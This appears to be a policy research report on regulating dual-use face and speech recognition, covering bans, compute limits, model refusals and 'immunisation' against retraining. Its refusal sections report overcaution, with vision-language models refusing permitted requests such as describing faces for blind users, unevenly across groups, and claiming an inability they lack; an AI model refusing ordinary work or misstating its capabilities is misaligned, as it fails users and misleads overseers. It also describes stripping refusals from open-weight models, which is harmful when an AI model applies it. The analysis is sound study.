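Some recommendations in *Dual Use Concerns* also fit recognition badly. Watermarks help readers tell machine-made text from a person's, but a police operator already knows where a match score came from. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, works when harmful output looks different from helpful output, but a face matcher's output is a correct match whether its use is helpful or repressive. The proposal to divide responsibility among developers, suppliers and users transfers better, since any of them may decide who is included in a gallery.

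Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that grant conditions do not reach the private companies that fund most of the AI they have in mind. They also complain that the biosecurity advisers asked scientists to imagine events "highly unlikely but still credible", which is hard to do in the lab. They defend the label largely for its political value, as a public acknowledgement that the technology can do serious harm.

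### Six comparisons with biology

| Question | Dual-use biology | Face and speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the likely misuser? | A terrorist, a careless laboratory or a hostile state | Often the state that writes the rules; also companies and individuals |
| What form does harm take? | One disaster, unlikely and enormous | Mostly small intrusions that add up |
| Where is the chokepoint? | Pathogen stocks, DNA suppliers, research grants | Galleries, phone networks, hosted services, police budgets |
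| When does someone judge? | Mainly before the experiment | At deployment, and again whenever the purpose changes |
| Do benefit and harm need the same capability? | Sometimes | Usually, in the model; often not, in the rest of the system |
| Can anyone undo a release? | Not a published method or an escaped virus | Not downloaded weights; but a state can switch off cameras and a vendor can cut off a customer |

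American dual-use policy assumes that the government wants to prevent the harm. With vision and speech recognition, the police force or intelligence service that misuses a system may belong to the same government that licenses it. The same problem arose in biology, where armies worked on anthrax and cholera as weapons. Governments responded with a treaty, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, because conditions on research grants could hardly have restrained the governments themselves. But one part of a state can restrain another, as when a British court ruled against a British police force in the South Wales case. Whether the misuser belongs to the state therefore matters most where courts and regulators cannot act against the police.

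Even an honest regulator would find privacy harms difficult to review when they build up from many small losses. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, distinguish "chops", which carry a significant and immediate risk of harm, from "nicks", which expose people a little more at little apparent risk. A biosafety panel multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss and may get an expected loss large enough to act on. For one doorbell camera, the loss of privacy is almost certain but tiny, so the expected loss looks negligible. The total across millions of cameras may be large, but nobody reviewing a single camera has reason to calculate it.

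Recognition can also cause sudden harm. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 after a face search linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Vagle notes in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that the software's maker had said police must independently corroborate its results.

Chokepoints in biology are physical, since someone who wants a virus needs a sample or a supplier of DNA. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) discusses such complementary inputs and notes that controls on chemical weapons restrict the chemicals more than the knowledge of how toxic they are. Face search similarly needs a gallery of photographs, and eavesdropping needs a tapped line. But governments hold many of the best galleries. When Selinger and Hartzog wrote, the FBI could scan about 640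 million photographs, compared with 145 million fingerprint records. Clearview AI, a private company, had collected three billion faces from the internet without asking permission.

Public funding is a more promising means of control here than Grinbaum and Adomaitis's account suggests, provided that the conditions apply to users and not researchers. Police departments, unlike most model developers, depend on public budgets. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2020, would have withheld some federal funds from state and local police whose governments did not halt use of the technology.

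A useful review of a model has to continue for as long as the system runs, because the model's purpose is so easy to change. An experiment on a flu virus has a limited range of plausible results, which a panel can discuss in advance. But an operator can load a list of missing children into a face-search system in the morning and a list of trade unionists in the afternoon, and a regulator would learn little about either list by reviewing the model beforehand. The 2026 American biology policy moves toward continuing review by requiring yearly checks and requiring work to stop after an unexpected result.

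In biology and chemistry, as in recognition, the same capability can serve helpful and harmful uses, but recognition is an extreme case. In 2021, two drug-discovery researchers reversed a setting in their software so that it sought toxicity instead of avoiding it. Anderljung and Hazell recount that the software produced more than 40,000 candidate toxins within a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. A vendor of such software could at least filter out the most toxic results, but a vendor of face-matching software can't filter matches in a comparable way because helpful and harmful ones look alike.

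Recognition does have one advantage, in that cameras, unlike viruses, do not spread by themselves. A government that changes its mind can take cameras down, delete galleries and cancel contracts, which gives regulators more room to correct mistakes than biologists have. Leaked face data is the exception, since people cannot change their faces as they would a password.

### Counting what a restriction costs

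Almost any attempt to block harmful uses also blocks some good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose estimating it with two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses the rule catches ÷ share of uses it catches by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse it catches ÷ average effect on a use it catches)

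Multiplying them gives the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. If the result is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it gives up, before counting the cost of enforcing it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose face matching does ten units of good for every unit of harm, so the value ratio is 0.1. Withdrawing it entirely would stop all good and bad uses, so the targetedness ratio would be 1 and the product 0.1. Society would give up ten units of benefit for each unit of harm it avoided. Now suppose a rule against live watchlist searches in public places ends half of the misuses and 1% of the good uses. Targetedness rises to 50 and the product to 5.

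That result depends on users obeying the rule rather than working around it. A police force might respond by searching recorded footage an hour later, which would leave most of the harm in place. On these numbers, the rule does more harm than good unless it removes at least a fifth of the harm from each misuse it catches.

The ratio also ignores scale. Suppose instead that face matching does 20 units of harm and 10 of good. A total ban scores 2, and the same rule, removing only a fifth of the harm it catches, scores 20. But the ban leaves society 10 units better off, while the rule leaves it only 1.9 units better off. Someone who thinks the harms are that large can reasonably prefer the ban despite its lower score.

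Anderljung and Hazell describe restricting a capability as a blunt tool because it acts so far ahead of the misuse, and they note that societies mostly punish crimes instead of removing the means to commit them. They favour it where later remedies fail, where the potential harm is very large, or where the restriction barely affects good uses. Some tools do so much more harm than good that the aim of restricting them is to destroy their value. Their example is DeepNude, an app that edited photographs of women to remove their clothes.

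For recognition, the condition about later remedies holds in some countries but not others. Rules on use might work where citizens can sue the police and win. But if no one can hold the police to account, misuse will not be punished afterwards, and withholding the technology may be the only step open to outsiders. Anderljung and Hazell explain American controls on selling advanced chips to China in a similar way.

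The framework cannot settle what counts as misuse. The paper calls the word "contentious and political" and keeps to cases that most people would condemn, such as tracking Uyghurs. But some participants in this debate see a live search for a man wanted for burglary as a benefit and others see it as a harm, so they would put it on opposite sides of the fraction and get opposite answers.

### Judging the flow of information

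Under the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it comes from, whatever technology is used. Five things describe a flow: the person the information concerns, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality or consent. A doctor follows the norms of medicine when she sends a patient's test results to a specialist, but violates them if she sends the same results to the patient's employer.

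The theory distinguishes several uses that the model cannot. Captions carry a lecturer's words to students who were meant to hear them. When an intelligence service transcribes a phone call, the words reach a recipient neither speaker chose, on terms neither accepted. Drishti's alerts to everyone nearby may be what a lost child's parents want, but when the missing person is an adult who left home deliberately, the alerts break the norm that strangers do not learn where she is.

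In Nissenbaum's theory, a breach of existing norms is a warning, but it can be justified. The test is whether the new practice serves the purposes of the setting, and wider values such as liberty and fairness, better than the old one did.

Streets are a harder case than clinics because people disagree about which of two established norms applies there. Passers-by can see one another but mostly do not know one another's names. Kaplan (2023), in *To be a face in the crowd*, argues that face recognition ends the anonymity of video and lets whoever collects it build detailed psychological profiles. A police officer might reply that constables have always looked out for wanted people and that software does the same thing faster.

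One response is to ask the public. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Facial Recognition* (2023), the legal scholar Matthew Kugler argues that lawmakers need to know which uses people find reasonable. Hartzog and colleagues regard this approach as part of the problem, writing that "there is no rule to stop us from tolerating everything." They argue that people get used to being watched, so a legal test based on their expectations permits a little more each year.

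Their criticism weakens the part of contextual integrity that relies on existing norms. It does less to weaken the further step, where a practice can still fail if it frightens people away from protests, even when everyone has come to accept it. But that step relies on the value of protest, and the customs of the setting add little to the argument.

### The case for a ban

Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, have argued since 2018 that rules on use cannot contain face recognition. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* they called it "a menace disguised as a gift". Part of their case is that faces are unusual. Cameras can capture them from far away, in large numbers and without the subject's knowledge, while taking a fingerprint normally requires contact. Covering one's face attracts suspicion. Governments already hold photographs with names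 attached. Faces can also prompt guesses about emotion, age or ethnicity.

Selinger and Hartzog suggest that a perfectly accurate system might be more dangerous than a less accurate one, because officials would find it irresistible and use it more often. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019), they also reject consent as a safeguard, calling it a "broken regulatory mechanism", partly because nobody can see the risks well enough to agree to them.

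Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that benign uses accustom people to face scanning, and that American law, which looks to what people expect, then protects them less. Obscurity here means the protection people have when information about them is hard to find or interpret. This argument would justify banning even harmless uses. On this view, a face-scanning boarding gate does harm even if it works perfectly and deletes every image, because it makes passengers readier to accept the next camera.

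This argument assumes that accepting harmless uses leads people to accept harmful ones, and that a ban would last longer than a limit on use. The second assumption needs more defence than it usually gets, since the same legislators who might loosen a watchlist rule could repeal a ban. Defenders of a ban can reply that it is easier to police, because an inspector only has to find the software, and that it prevents the habit from forming. A ban also denies a future government a working system, but this advantage is smaller than it looks if the photographs and cameras are already in place, as Selinger and Hartzog themselves stress, because such a government would mainly need to buy the software and connect it.

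In *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, Stark (2019), then a researcher at Microsoft, raises a different objection, that the basic wrong is to "attach numerical values to the human face at all". Racism has long worked by reducing people to measurements and ranking them, and he argues that software that turns faces into numbers repeats this process whatever its makers intend. In his view, the technology would be discriminatory even if it never made an error. He compares it to plutonium, which has a few specialised, tightly controlled uses but is unsuitable for everyday ones.

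The objection fits some products well. Stark describes FaceApp, whose "Hot" filter lightened people's skin and whose makers later released filters named after races. Face matching is a less obvious target, because an embedding is trained to distinguish individuals and carries no label for race. It still raises concerns about race, because false match rates differ widely between groups. But Stark's argument requires that comparing faces leads to ranking people, and it is hard to see how that happens when a phone checks its owner's face against her own stored image. He would probably answer that she has a passcode and gains little from the scan. That answer depends on the benefit being small, so it would fail for someone who cannot type a passcode.

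Stark allows one possible exception, for devices that help visually impaired people, which the US Food and Drug Administration might regulate like clinical health apps. Someone would have to write conditions for the device, check that it stays within them, and stop the same model from running on a shop's cameras. Even a near-total ban therefore depends on rules that separate uses, though for far fewer products.

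### The case for regulating uses

Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, is among the most persistent opponents of a ban. Gikay (2023), in *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, argues for what he calls incrementalism, in which regulators work sector by sector, begin with existing law, respond to evidence of actual harm and keep the rules easy to amend. He recommends national rules for live police searches that set who may go on a watchlist and limit where, when and in what circumstances officers may use the cameras. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, also recommends independent authorisation for the deployments that most need scrutiny.

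His best argument is that a ban prevents anyone from learning which safeguards work, as well as removing a tool that finds wanted people. British police ran live searches for years, and independent testers audited the software twice. If Parliament had banned the technology at the start, none of those results would exist.

Gikay also rejects the view that every passer-by must agree. Policing by consent, an idea dating back to the 1829 instructions to London's new police, means that the community broadly accepts the police, and Britain's camera code uses "consent" in that sense. He is right that requiring individual consent would rule out most public cameras. But his reading puts more weight on general public acceptance, which Hartzog and Selinger think surveillance itself produces.

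Both sides cite the public's acceptance of surveillance cameras. Gikay (2025), in *Policing Facial Recognition*, recalls a 2002 poster announcing cameras on London buses with the slogan "Secure Beneath the Watchful Eyes". The head of Privacy International, a campaign group, found it "acutely disturbing". Two decades later most people accept the cameras, and Gikay concludes that they came to see the benefits. Hartzog and colleagues list street cameras among the things people have been worn down into accepting. Acceptance alone doesn't show which reading is right. It would help to know whether people still approve once they learn how operators use the footage, and whether those uses have expanded beyond the ones the public first heard about.

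On chilling effects, meaning the fear that keeps people from lawful activities, Gikay points to the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival in London, where police used live face recognition and an estimated two million people came. This is fair evidence that a street party can still draw a large crowd when police use the technology. It is weak evidence about who stayed away, and weaker still about political demonstrations, where Gikay grants that the concern is real.

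Incrementalism also assumes that harm will show up in the evidence, but a dispute about bias shows how hard it can be to detect. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's system with 400 volunteers in a crowd estimated at 130,000. At a threshold of 0.56, the system produced 22 false matches for Black volunteers and 3 for white volunteers. The counts were 11 and 0 at 0.58, 4 and 0 at 0.60, and none for either group at 0.64, the setting the force uses. The academics Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray object that a test with no errors cannot reveal whether errors affect some groups more than others. Gikay answers that the steady decline in false matches shows that the threshold works.

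A higher threshold clearly reduces false matches, but the test cannot show how the rare remaining ones would be distributed among millions of faces. A regulator who waits for proof of harm may wait a long time, and even longer when the harm is diffuse, as with small losses of privacy.

The case against a ban is easier to make for consumer products. Caleb Watney, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Democrats Weigh Restricting Private-Sector Use of Facial Recognition*, said that people have plenty of choice over phones and photo storage, and dismissed the comparison with plutonium as little more than sloganeering. He admitted that cases where people have not clearly opted in are harder, so his argument covers phone locks but not street cameras.

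So the case for regulated use depends on courts or inspectors being willing to enforce the limits, and on harms becoming visible while there is still time to act. Britain, Gikay's main example, meets the first condition better than many of the countries where people fear the technology most. The case for a ban depends on limited use leading to broader use, and on the ban holding. Observation can show whether limits on watchlists last once cameras are running.

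The case for a ban is weaker for speech transcription, because a ban would take captions from deaf people and the argument from the peculiarities of the face does not apply. Legislators can also build on older rules for wiretaps. Selinger and Hartzog ask why the United States has no comparable federal rules for police face searches. A wiretap rule governs who may listen to a line, whatever equipment they use, so it still applies when the software changes. But automatic transcription removes an unwritten limit, the number of people an agency could afford to pay to listen. Where the law relied on that limit, legislators would have to replace it, for instance by capping how many calls an agency may transcribe or how long it may keep the text.

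## Experiments on the models: can size, cost or training separate the uses?

If monitoring a whole population's speech took much larger models or far more chips than captioning a lecture, regulators could limit model size or computing power without restricting captioning. Developers might also train models to refuse repressive requests. Researchers have now measured enough to test both ideas.

### How small the models have become

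Engineers score transcription by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number spoken. At 10%, a transcript has about one mistake for every ten words spoken.

By that measure, useful transcription now fits on a chip that costs about five dollars. Toys and household gadgets built around such chips have mostly recognised a short list of commands or sent the audio to a server. *Oído* (Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez, 2026) describes an English model that transcribes unrestricted speech on one core of such a chip. The first version took about twice as long as the speech, mainly because the chip had to reread the whole 14-megabyte model for each short chunk of sound. A redesigned 7.7-megabyte model takes 0.72 seconds for each second of audio. Its error rate was 7.1% on clear audiobook recordings and 16.4% on harder ones. With this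 design, a toy would never have to send a child's voice to a company, and a hidden microphone would have to send only text, which takes up about two thousand times less room than uncompressed audio.

Part of the saving comes from storing each parameter in fewer bits. In *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR*, Banfic, Fan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) did this to a speech model with about 600 million parameters. The file shrank from 2.47 to 0.67 gigabytes, and the average error rate across eight English test sets rose only from 8.03% to 8.20%. Error rates on the individual sets ranged from 2.4% on clean audiobooks to 17% on recorded meetings. The compressed model ran about seven times faster than real time on 32 cores of a server processor, but it would be slower on a laptop.

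Phones can run bigger models than that. Li, Park and colleagues (2026), in *AS²D*, ran audio models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters on four Android phones. These models normally write one token (a word fragment) at a time. The team had a small model guess several tokens ahead from the audio while the large one checked the guesses, which raised transcription speed by 42% to 76%. The larger model kept up with a ten-minute stream of audio. *Samsone* (2026) presents a family of smaller open audio models, whose main member has 134 million parameters. On the ordinary processor of a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, the family produced 39 to 125 tokens a second.

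A customer who loses access to a hosted speech service can therefore switch to an open model with little loss of accuracy. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems, 74 of them open, in figures updated to March 2026. On short English clips, the best system was an open one from Cohere, with an error rate of 5.4%, compared with 5.5% for the best hosted system. Hosted systems led on longer recordings, where the best had an error rate of 7.3% and the best open model 9.7%.

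Face-matching models have been small for longer. MobileFaceNets, a 2018 family of networks for phones, includes a four-megabyte version, and its fastest member processed a face in 18 milliseconds. Vision-language models are larger. One of the smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family has four billion parameters and occupies about two gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which a recent laptop or expensive phone can hold.

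Language affects accuracy more than model size does. *Flavors of Moonshine* (2025) reports that Whisper Tiny, one of OpenAI's smallest speech models, has error rates of 12% in English and 60% in Vietnamese. The paper's own tiny models, which each handle a single language, had error rates 48% lower on average than Whisper Tiny's and also beat a Whisper model nine times their size. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) supports more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no speech recogniser had covered before, in open models that start at 300 million parameters. A community can add its own language with a handful of recordings, and so can a police force that has recordings of that community.

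### A million calls an hour

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to transcribe a million phone calls an hour, the number that an Israeli military unit recording Palestinian calls was aiming for, according to a 2025 *Guardian* report. If the average call lasts three minutes, that is 50,000 hours of audio every hour. Listening to it all would take 50,000 people at any given moment. If a chip transcribes at 100 times real time, 500 chips would keep up.

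Measured speeds raise that number a lot in some cases and lower it a lot in others. Srivastav and colleagues ran the open models on the same type of chip, the Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor from 2020. The table uses their results for English recordings longer than 30 seconds.

| Open model | Languages | Speed (times real time) | Word error rate | Chips for 50,000 hours of audio an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
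| Whisper Large v3 | 99 | 68.6 | 11.2% | 729 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 99 | 148 | 11.0% | 338 |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 14 | 418 | 9.7% | 120 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 25 | 1,000 | 10.7% | 50 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 1 | 2,790 | 12.9% | 18 |

The forty-fold spread comes largely from how the models produce text. Whisper produces it one piece at a time, whereas the last model in the table labels every slice of sound at once, which is much faster and somewhat less accurate.

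These counts assume that calls arrive evenly and every chip stays busy, so a real system would need spare capacity for busy hours. It would still be cheap. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour per A100, Whisper Large v3 would cost about $1,460 an hour, or a seventh of a cent per call.

But the fastest models serve few languages, and an agency has to take calls in whatever language people speak. Whisper accepts Arabic, but its accuracy depends heavily on the variety. In *Zero-Shot Context-Aware ASR for Diverse Arabic Varieties* (2025), Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of about 16% on Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news broadcasts, and about 58% on dialects. It also wrote phrases nobody had said, such as an invitation to subscribe to the channel, presumably because it was trained on captions of internet videos.

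*Arab Voices* (2026) compares 14 models across dialects. Error rates ranged from 46% to 83% on Palestinian speech and from 11% to 34% on one set of Syrian recordings. The recordings probably explain some of that difference, because every model had an error rate between 48% and 56% on a second Syrian set, from Damascus. Newer systems make fewer errors. *Sada-ASR* (2026) collects published results from an Arabic leaderboard, where an Arabic model from Cohere averages a 26% error rate over six test sets and Whisper Large v3 averages 37%.

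A transcript with a third of its words wrong may still be good enough to search. In *Almieyar* (2026), a test in which speakers described pictures in their own Arabic dialects, the best system was OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o Transcribe. It had an error rate of 34.9% by word but only 16.5% by character. Many of the mistakes involved short grammatical particles or the weak letters that can double as vowels. Search software that allows for approximate spelling could still find many of the names an analyst wanted. It would also find wrong ones, and those mistakes would harm speakers of the dialects that recognisers handle worst.

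### What a limit on computing would catch

Some rules treat computing power as a sign of danger. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examines what such limits miss.

Puri started with more than 5,000 open language models on a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri concedes that developers sometimes tune models to popular tests, so part of that gain may not reflect real improvement. The leaderboard covers text models, not vision or speech recognisers, though the speech results above point the same way.

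The study then estimates the computing needed for four harmful campaigns, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They are an email fraud modelled on one that cost the network company Ubiquiti over $46 million in 2015, a botnet that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum, the mass production of fake nude images, and phone scams that imitate a relative's voice. The basic sum is simple:

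Computing rate needed = total work of all the steps ÷ time available

A step might be one image, one email or a few seconds of speech. Puri measured the work on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and repeatedly drew random values for uncertain quantities such as the length of a post or the size of the model. Puri then widened the resulting range tenfold at each end. For every campaign, a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop could handle much of the range. Ten V100s, which Puri priced at some thousands of dollars second-hand, would exceed the upper estimate for all four campaigns.

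Puri also estimated the computing needed for five kinds of ordinary work: object detection for a self-driving car, protein-structure prediction, screening a company's email for fraud, training a recommendation system, and transcription for a 20-seat call centre. Puri reports that each needs more than any of the campaigns, so lowering the limit enough to stop the botnet would also block all five.

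The call-centre example does not fit that claim well. Puri puts a day's transcription at 10 to 100 trillion operations, the smallest figure of the five. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. The smallest botnet in the simulation writes 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each with a two-billion-parameter model, so it would need about 10,000 trillion operations. Either the call-centre figure is too low or the finding does not extend to transcription. Protein prediction and recommendation training do overlap with the botnet's range, which is enough to support Puri's main point that no limit neatly separates harmful work from ordinary work.

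Puri did not simulate surveillance, and grants that it differs from fraud in one respect. A small disinformation campaign can do great damage, whereas surveillance does more harm as it reaches more people, and monitoring each additional person takes more computing. Limits on computing would therefore slow surveillance somewhat.

The transcription estimate suggests that a limit on computing would do little to separate the uses. An hour of speech takes the same computing whether it comes from a lecture or a wiretap, so a limit can restrict only the number of hours transcribed. YouTube has said that its users upload more than 30,000 hours of video every hour. Captioning all of it would take 60% of the computing needed to transcribe a million calls, so a limit just high enough to allow the captioning would also let the agency transcribe three in five of those calls. An agency monitoring only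 one city or one trade union would need far less computing than the captioning service, so any limit that allowed the service would also allow the monitoring.

Face search needs even less computation. Comparing two embeddings of 512 numbers takes about a thousand operations, so the billion comparisons in the street-camera example at the start of the report take about a trillion, which a good laptop's graphics chip can finish in about a second. Converting each face into an embedding takes more computation than searching with it, and a phone has to do the same conversion when its owner unlocks it by face.

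Describing pictures has also become cheap. Stanley cites a calculation by the programmer Simon Willison that Google's Gemini could analyse all 68,000 images in Willison's personal library for $1.68. At that rate, analysing a hundred million photographs would cost about $2,500.

Puri discusses judging a model by what it can do instead of by the computing it uses. Examiners could test language models for skill at deception and restrict those that do well. A similar test for face matchers would measure how reliably they match faces, so examiners would restrict the best phone locks.

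### Training a model to refuse

Developers can train vision-language models to refuse some instructions, but they can't do this with a face matcher or an ordinary transcriber, which takes no instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with vision, which accepts images, to refuse some requests before releasing it in 2023. When OpenAI's testers asked the model to identify people in photographs, including celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI employees, it refused more than 98% of the time, according to the safety document OpenAI published with the release.

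Outside researchers have a good reason not to repeat that test on strangers, since a correct answer would expose the person in the picture. For *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) instead created 40 fictional individuals, each with ten images and a written description, and put questions in English and Chinese to more than 50 models. Some questions asked whether two pictures showed the same person. Others required a chain of steps, for instance from a face to a place to an identity. The benchmark tests whether a model can link clues in the material it is given, not whether it can name a stranger from memory. An investigator with a folder of photographs and documents would want a model that can link clues.

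| Model | Questions refused | Correct overall | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 45% | 46% | 91% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 39% | 56% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 4% | 83% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba, open-weight) | 1% | 87% | 88% |

Sun and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure, which is why GPT-5 comes last overall. When it answered, it was right 91% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o and more often than the two models that rarely refused. That figure may overstate its ability, since the questions it refused could have been harder, but refusal clearly hid a good deal of skill. Smaller models were not much safer either, as a Qwen3-VL model with four billion parameters scored 87.1% and one with 32 billion scored 87.4%.

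GPT-5 also refused inconsistently. It refused 30% of questions on its lowest reasoning setting and 68% on its highest. On the middle setting, it refused 56% of questions in Chinese and 43% in English. It scored 29% on English questions that took a single step from one fact about a person to another, and 89% on questions that linked written clues to pictures. Across all the models, refusals averaged 11% on the single-step questions and 4% on those linking clues to pictures, so a user who works from documents and context is refused much less often than one who asks about a person directly.

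The wording of a request matters as well. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested image models from OpenAI and Google on computer-generated faces. Both models consistently declined when asked whether a person was gay or straight. When asked to alter the face so that the person looked gay or straight, Google's model almost always complied, while OpenAI's still refused 17% to 30% of requests after five attempts, depending on the set of faces.

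OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request on one run and produced a picture for the same request on the next. A separate program could tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the models' pictures reflected the stereotype that their written answers avoided.

Models often give a reason when they refuse, such as being unable to identify people in images. These explanations are a product of training, so they are not evidence of what the model can do or why it declined. The claim of inability is false for a model that, when it answers, identifies people from their faces correctly nine times in ten.

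### What refusal costs

Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers over video. In March 2023 it began testing GPT-4 as another source of descriptions, and by September about 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's safety document. Many wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves.

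During the trial the app stopped describing faces and displayed a privacy notice instead. Jonathan Mosen, a blind user in New Zealand, told the *New York Times* that he was disappointed, because he felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

Companies had other options, and Microsoft, for example, has limited which customers may use its face service. OpenAI served a very large public with one general model, and blocking anything to do with faces was the simplest restriction to apply. The block also covered descriptions of a smile or a haircut, which don't identify anyone. OpenAI said it was developing a way to describe faces without naming people, and that it hoped one day to let blind users identify people as sighted people do.

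That second hope is much harder to fulfil, because the vendor receives a photograph and a question, and neither shows whether the user is blind, or whether the man in the picture is her brother or a journalist she is tracking. One compromise would be to let users introduce their own friends and family, so that the assistant recognises only them.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this with 23 models in *MMPB*. They introduced a person, animal, object or fictional character under a placeholder name, using either two pictures or a short description, and then asked questions about new images. The table gives the average scores for questions asked straight after the introduction.

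| Kind of question | Open models | Closed commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 76% | 79% |
| Recognising an animal | 69% | 73% |
| Recognising a person | 74% | 69% |
| Applying a person's likes and dislikes | 53% | 37% |

The closed models did better with animals and objects, and worse with people. Kim and colleagues attribute this to safety training, and recorded closed models giving evasive answers about people the user had deliberately introduced. The explanation fits the pattern, but scores varied widely within each group of models. Most of the human portraits came from films, and developers have particular reason to stop a model from recognising actors, so closed models might have less trouble with family photos.

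Models can also refuse to describe some groups of people more often than others. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models declined to describe people from five demographic groups. Four of the models almost never refused. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of requests about Asian people and 37% of requests about white people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% for Asian people and 49% for Middle Eastern people. A blind person who relied on either model would get less help with pictures of some groups than of others.

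A model that could judge the purpose behind a request would refuse less often and more fairly. Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, studied requests whose danger, if any, appears only when the picture and the words are combined. They gave a four-billion-parameter vision-language model notes on the user's likely intent alongside each request. Existing notes often guessed at bad motives. With them, the share of answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%, and the share that were both safe and helpful fell from 25.0% to 11.7%.

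Deng and colleagues then wrote new notes that kept to what the picture and words showed and left doubtful cases open. Refusals fell to 12.1%, and 41.7% of answers were both safe and helpful. They also trained the model with the new notes, and it improved without being given them in use.

So careful training can reduce needless refusals when the request contains some evidence of danger. A photograph of a face with the question "Who is this?" contains none, because a stalker and someone trying to trace a relative would send the same request.

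### Models that resist retraining

Refusals also depend on the vendor keeping control of the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals unobserved. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes models on local hardware as hard or impossible to monitor, and warns that cheaper ways to adapt a model make harmful behaviour easier to obtain.

Solaiman and colleagues list cost as one remaining obstacle. Running the open-weight language model Llama 3.1 405B in its original precision took at least $300,000 worth of graphics processors. Recognition models don't face this obstacle because they run on a phone or less. Solaiman and colleagues also count privacy among the benefits of local hosting, but transcribing speech locally lets a police force keep its targets secret from the vendor just as it lets a doctor protect her patients' secrets.

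Some researchers have therefore tried to build the restriction into the parameters themselves, so that a released model is hard to train later on a barred task. They call this immunisation. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) sets three requirements: the barred task must be harder to learn from the immunised model than from the raw data, other tasks must not become harder to learn, and the model must remain good at its original task.

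The method relies on a quantity called the condition number, κ. Here it compares the directions in which the model's internal features vary most and least for a given task. Ordinary training proceeds by repeated small corrections. In the simplest case, with the best choice of step size, each correction leaves a fraction of the remaining error equal to

(κ − 1) ÷ (κ + 1)

Halving the error takes about four steps when κ is 10 and about 350 when κ is 1,000. The immunised model has a high κ for the barred task and a low one for everything else, so it can still learn the barred task, but only slowly.

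Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four immunisation methods on image generators and image classifiers, and ran some further tests on language models. The methods can work against the retraining their designers anticipated. But when Li and colleagues varied the retraining conditions one at a time, the protection weakened substantially, and in many cases the model relearned the barred skill nearly as well as an unprotected one. They warn that earlier evaluations, which stayed close to the designers' assumptions, may have given a false sense of security.

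Better methods may appear, but phone locks and watchlists would still rely on the same skill, matching faces. In these experiments, the barred skills, such as imitating a particular painter's style or recognising models of car, were easy to tell apart from the permitted ones. Immunisation could at most stop a general image model from being turned into a good face matcher, and that would achieve little while a good face matcher can be downloaded as a file of a few megabytes.

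In speech recognition, the only skill a developer could plausibly remove is the ability to transcribe a particular language. A vendor that did so to prevent mass transcription of a persecuted minority's calls would also take captions away from that minority's deaf members.

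## Research and trade data: how closely civilian and surveillance recognition are tied

Phone locks and police watchlists can both use face recognition. If each came from different laboratories and companies and had different customers, a government could regulate one and leave the other alone. Researchers have tested how separate the two are by tracing the technology through patents, Chinese police contracts and international sales.

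### From conference papers to patents

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues linked more than 19,000 computer-vision papers to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The papers come from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020. *Nature* published a revised version of the study in 2025.

A team of six first read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line, including the figures. They had randomly selected ten pairs for each publication year, each made up of a paper and a patent citing it. They classified each document by the most specific kind of human data it targeted.

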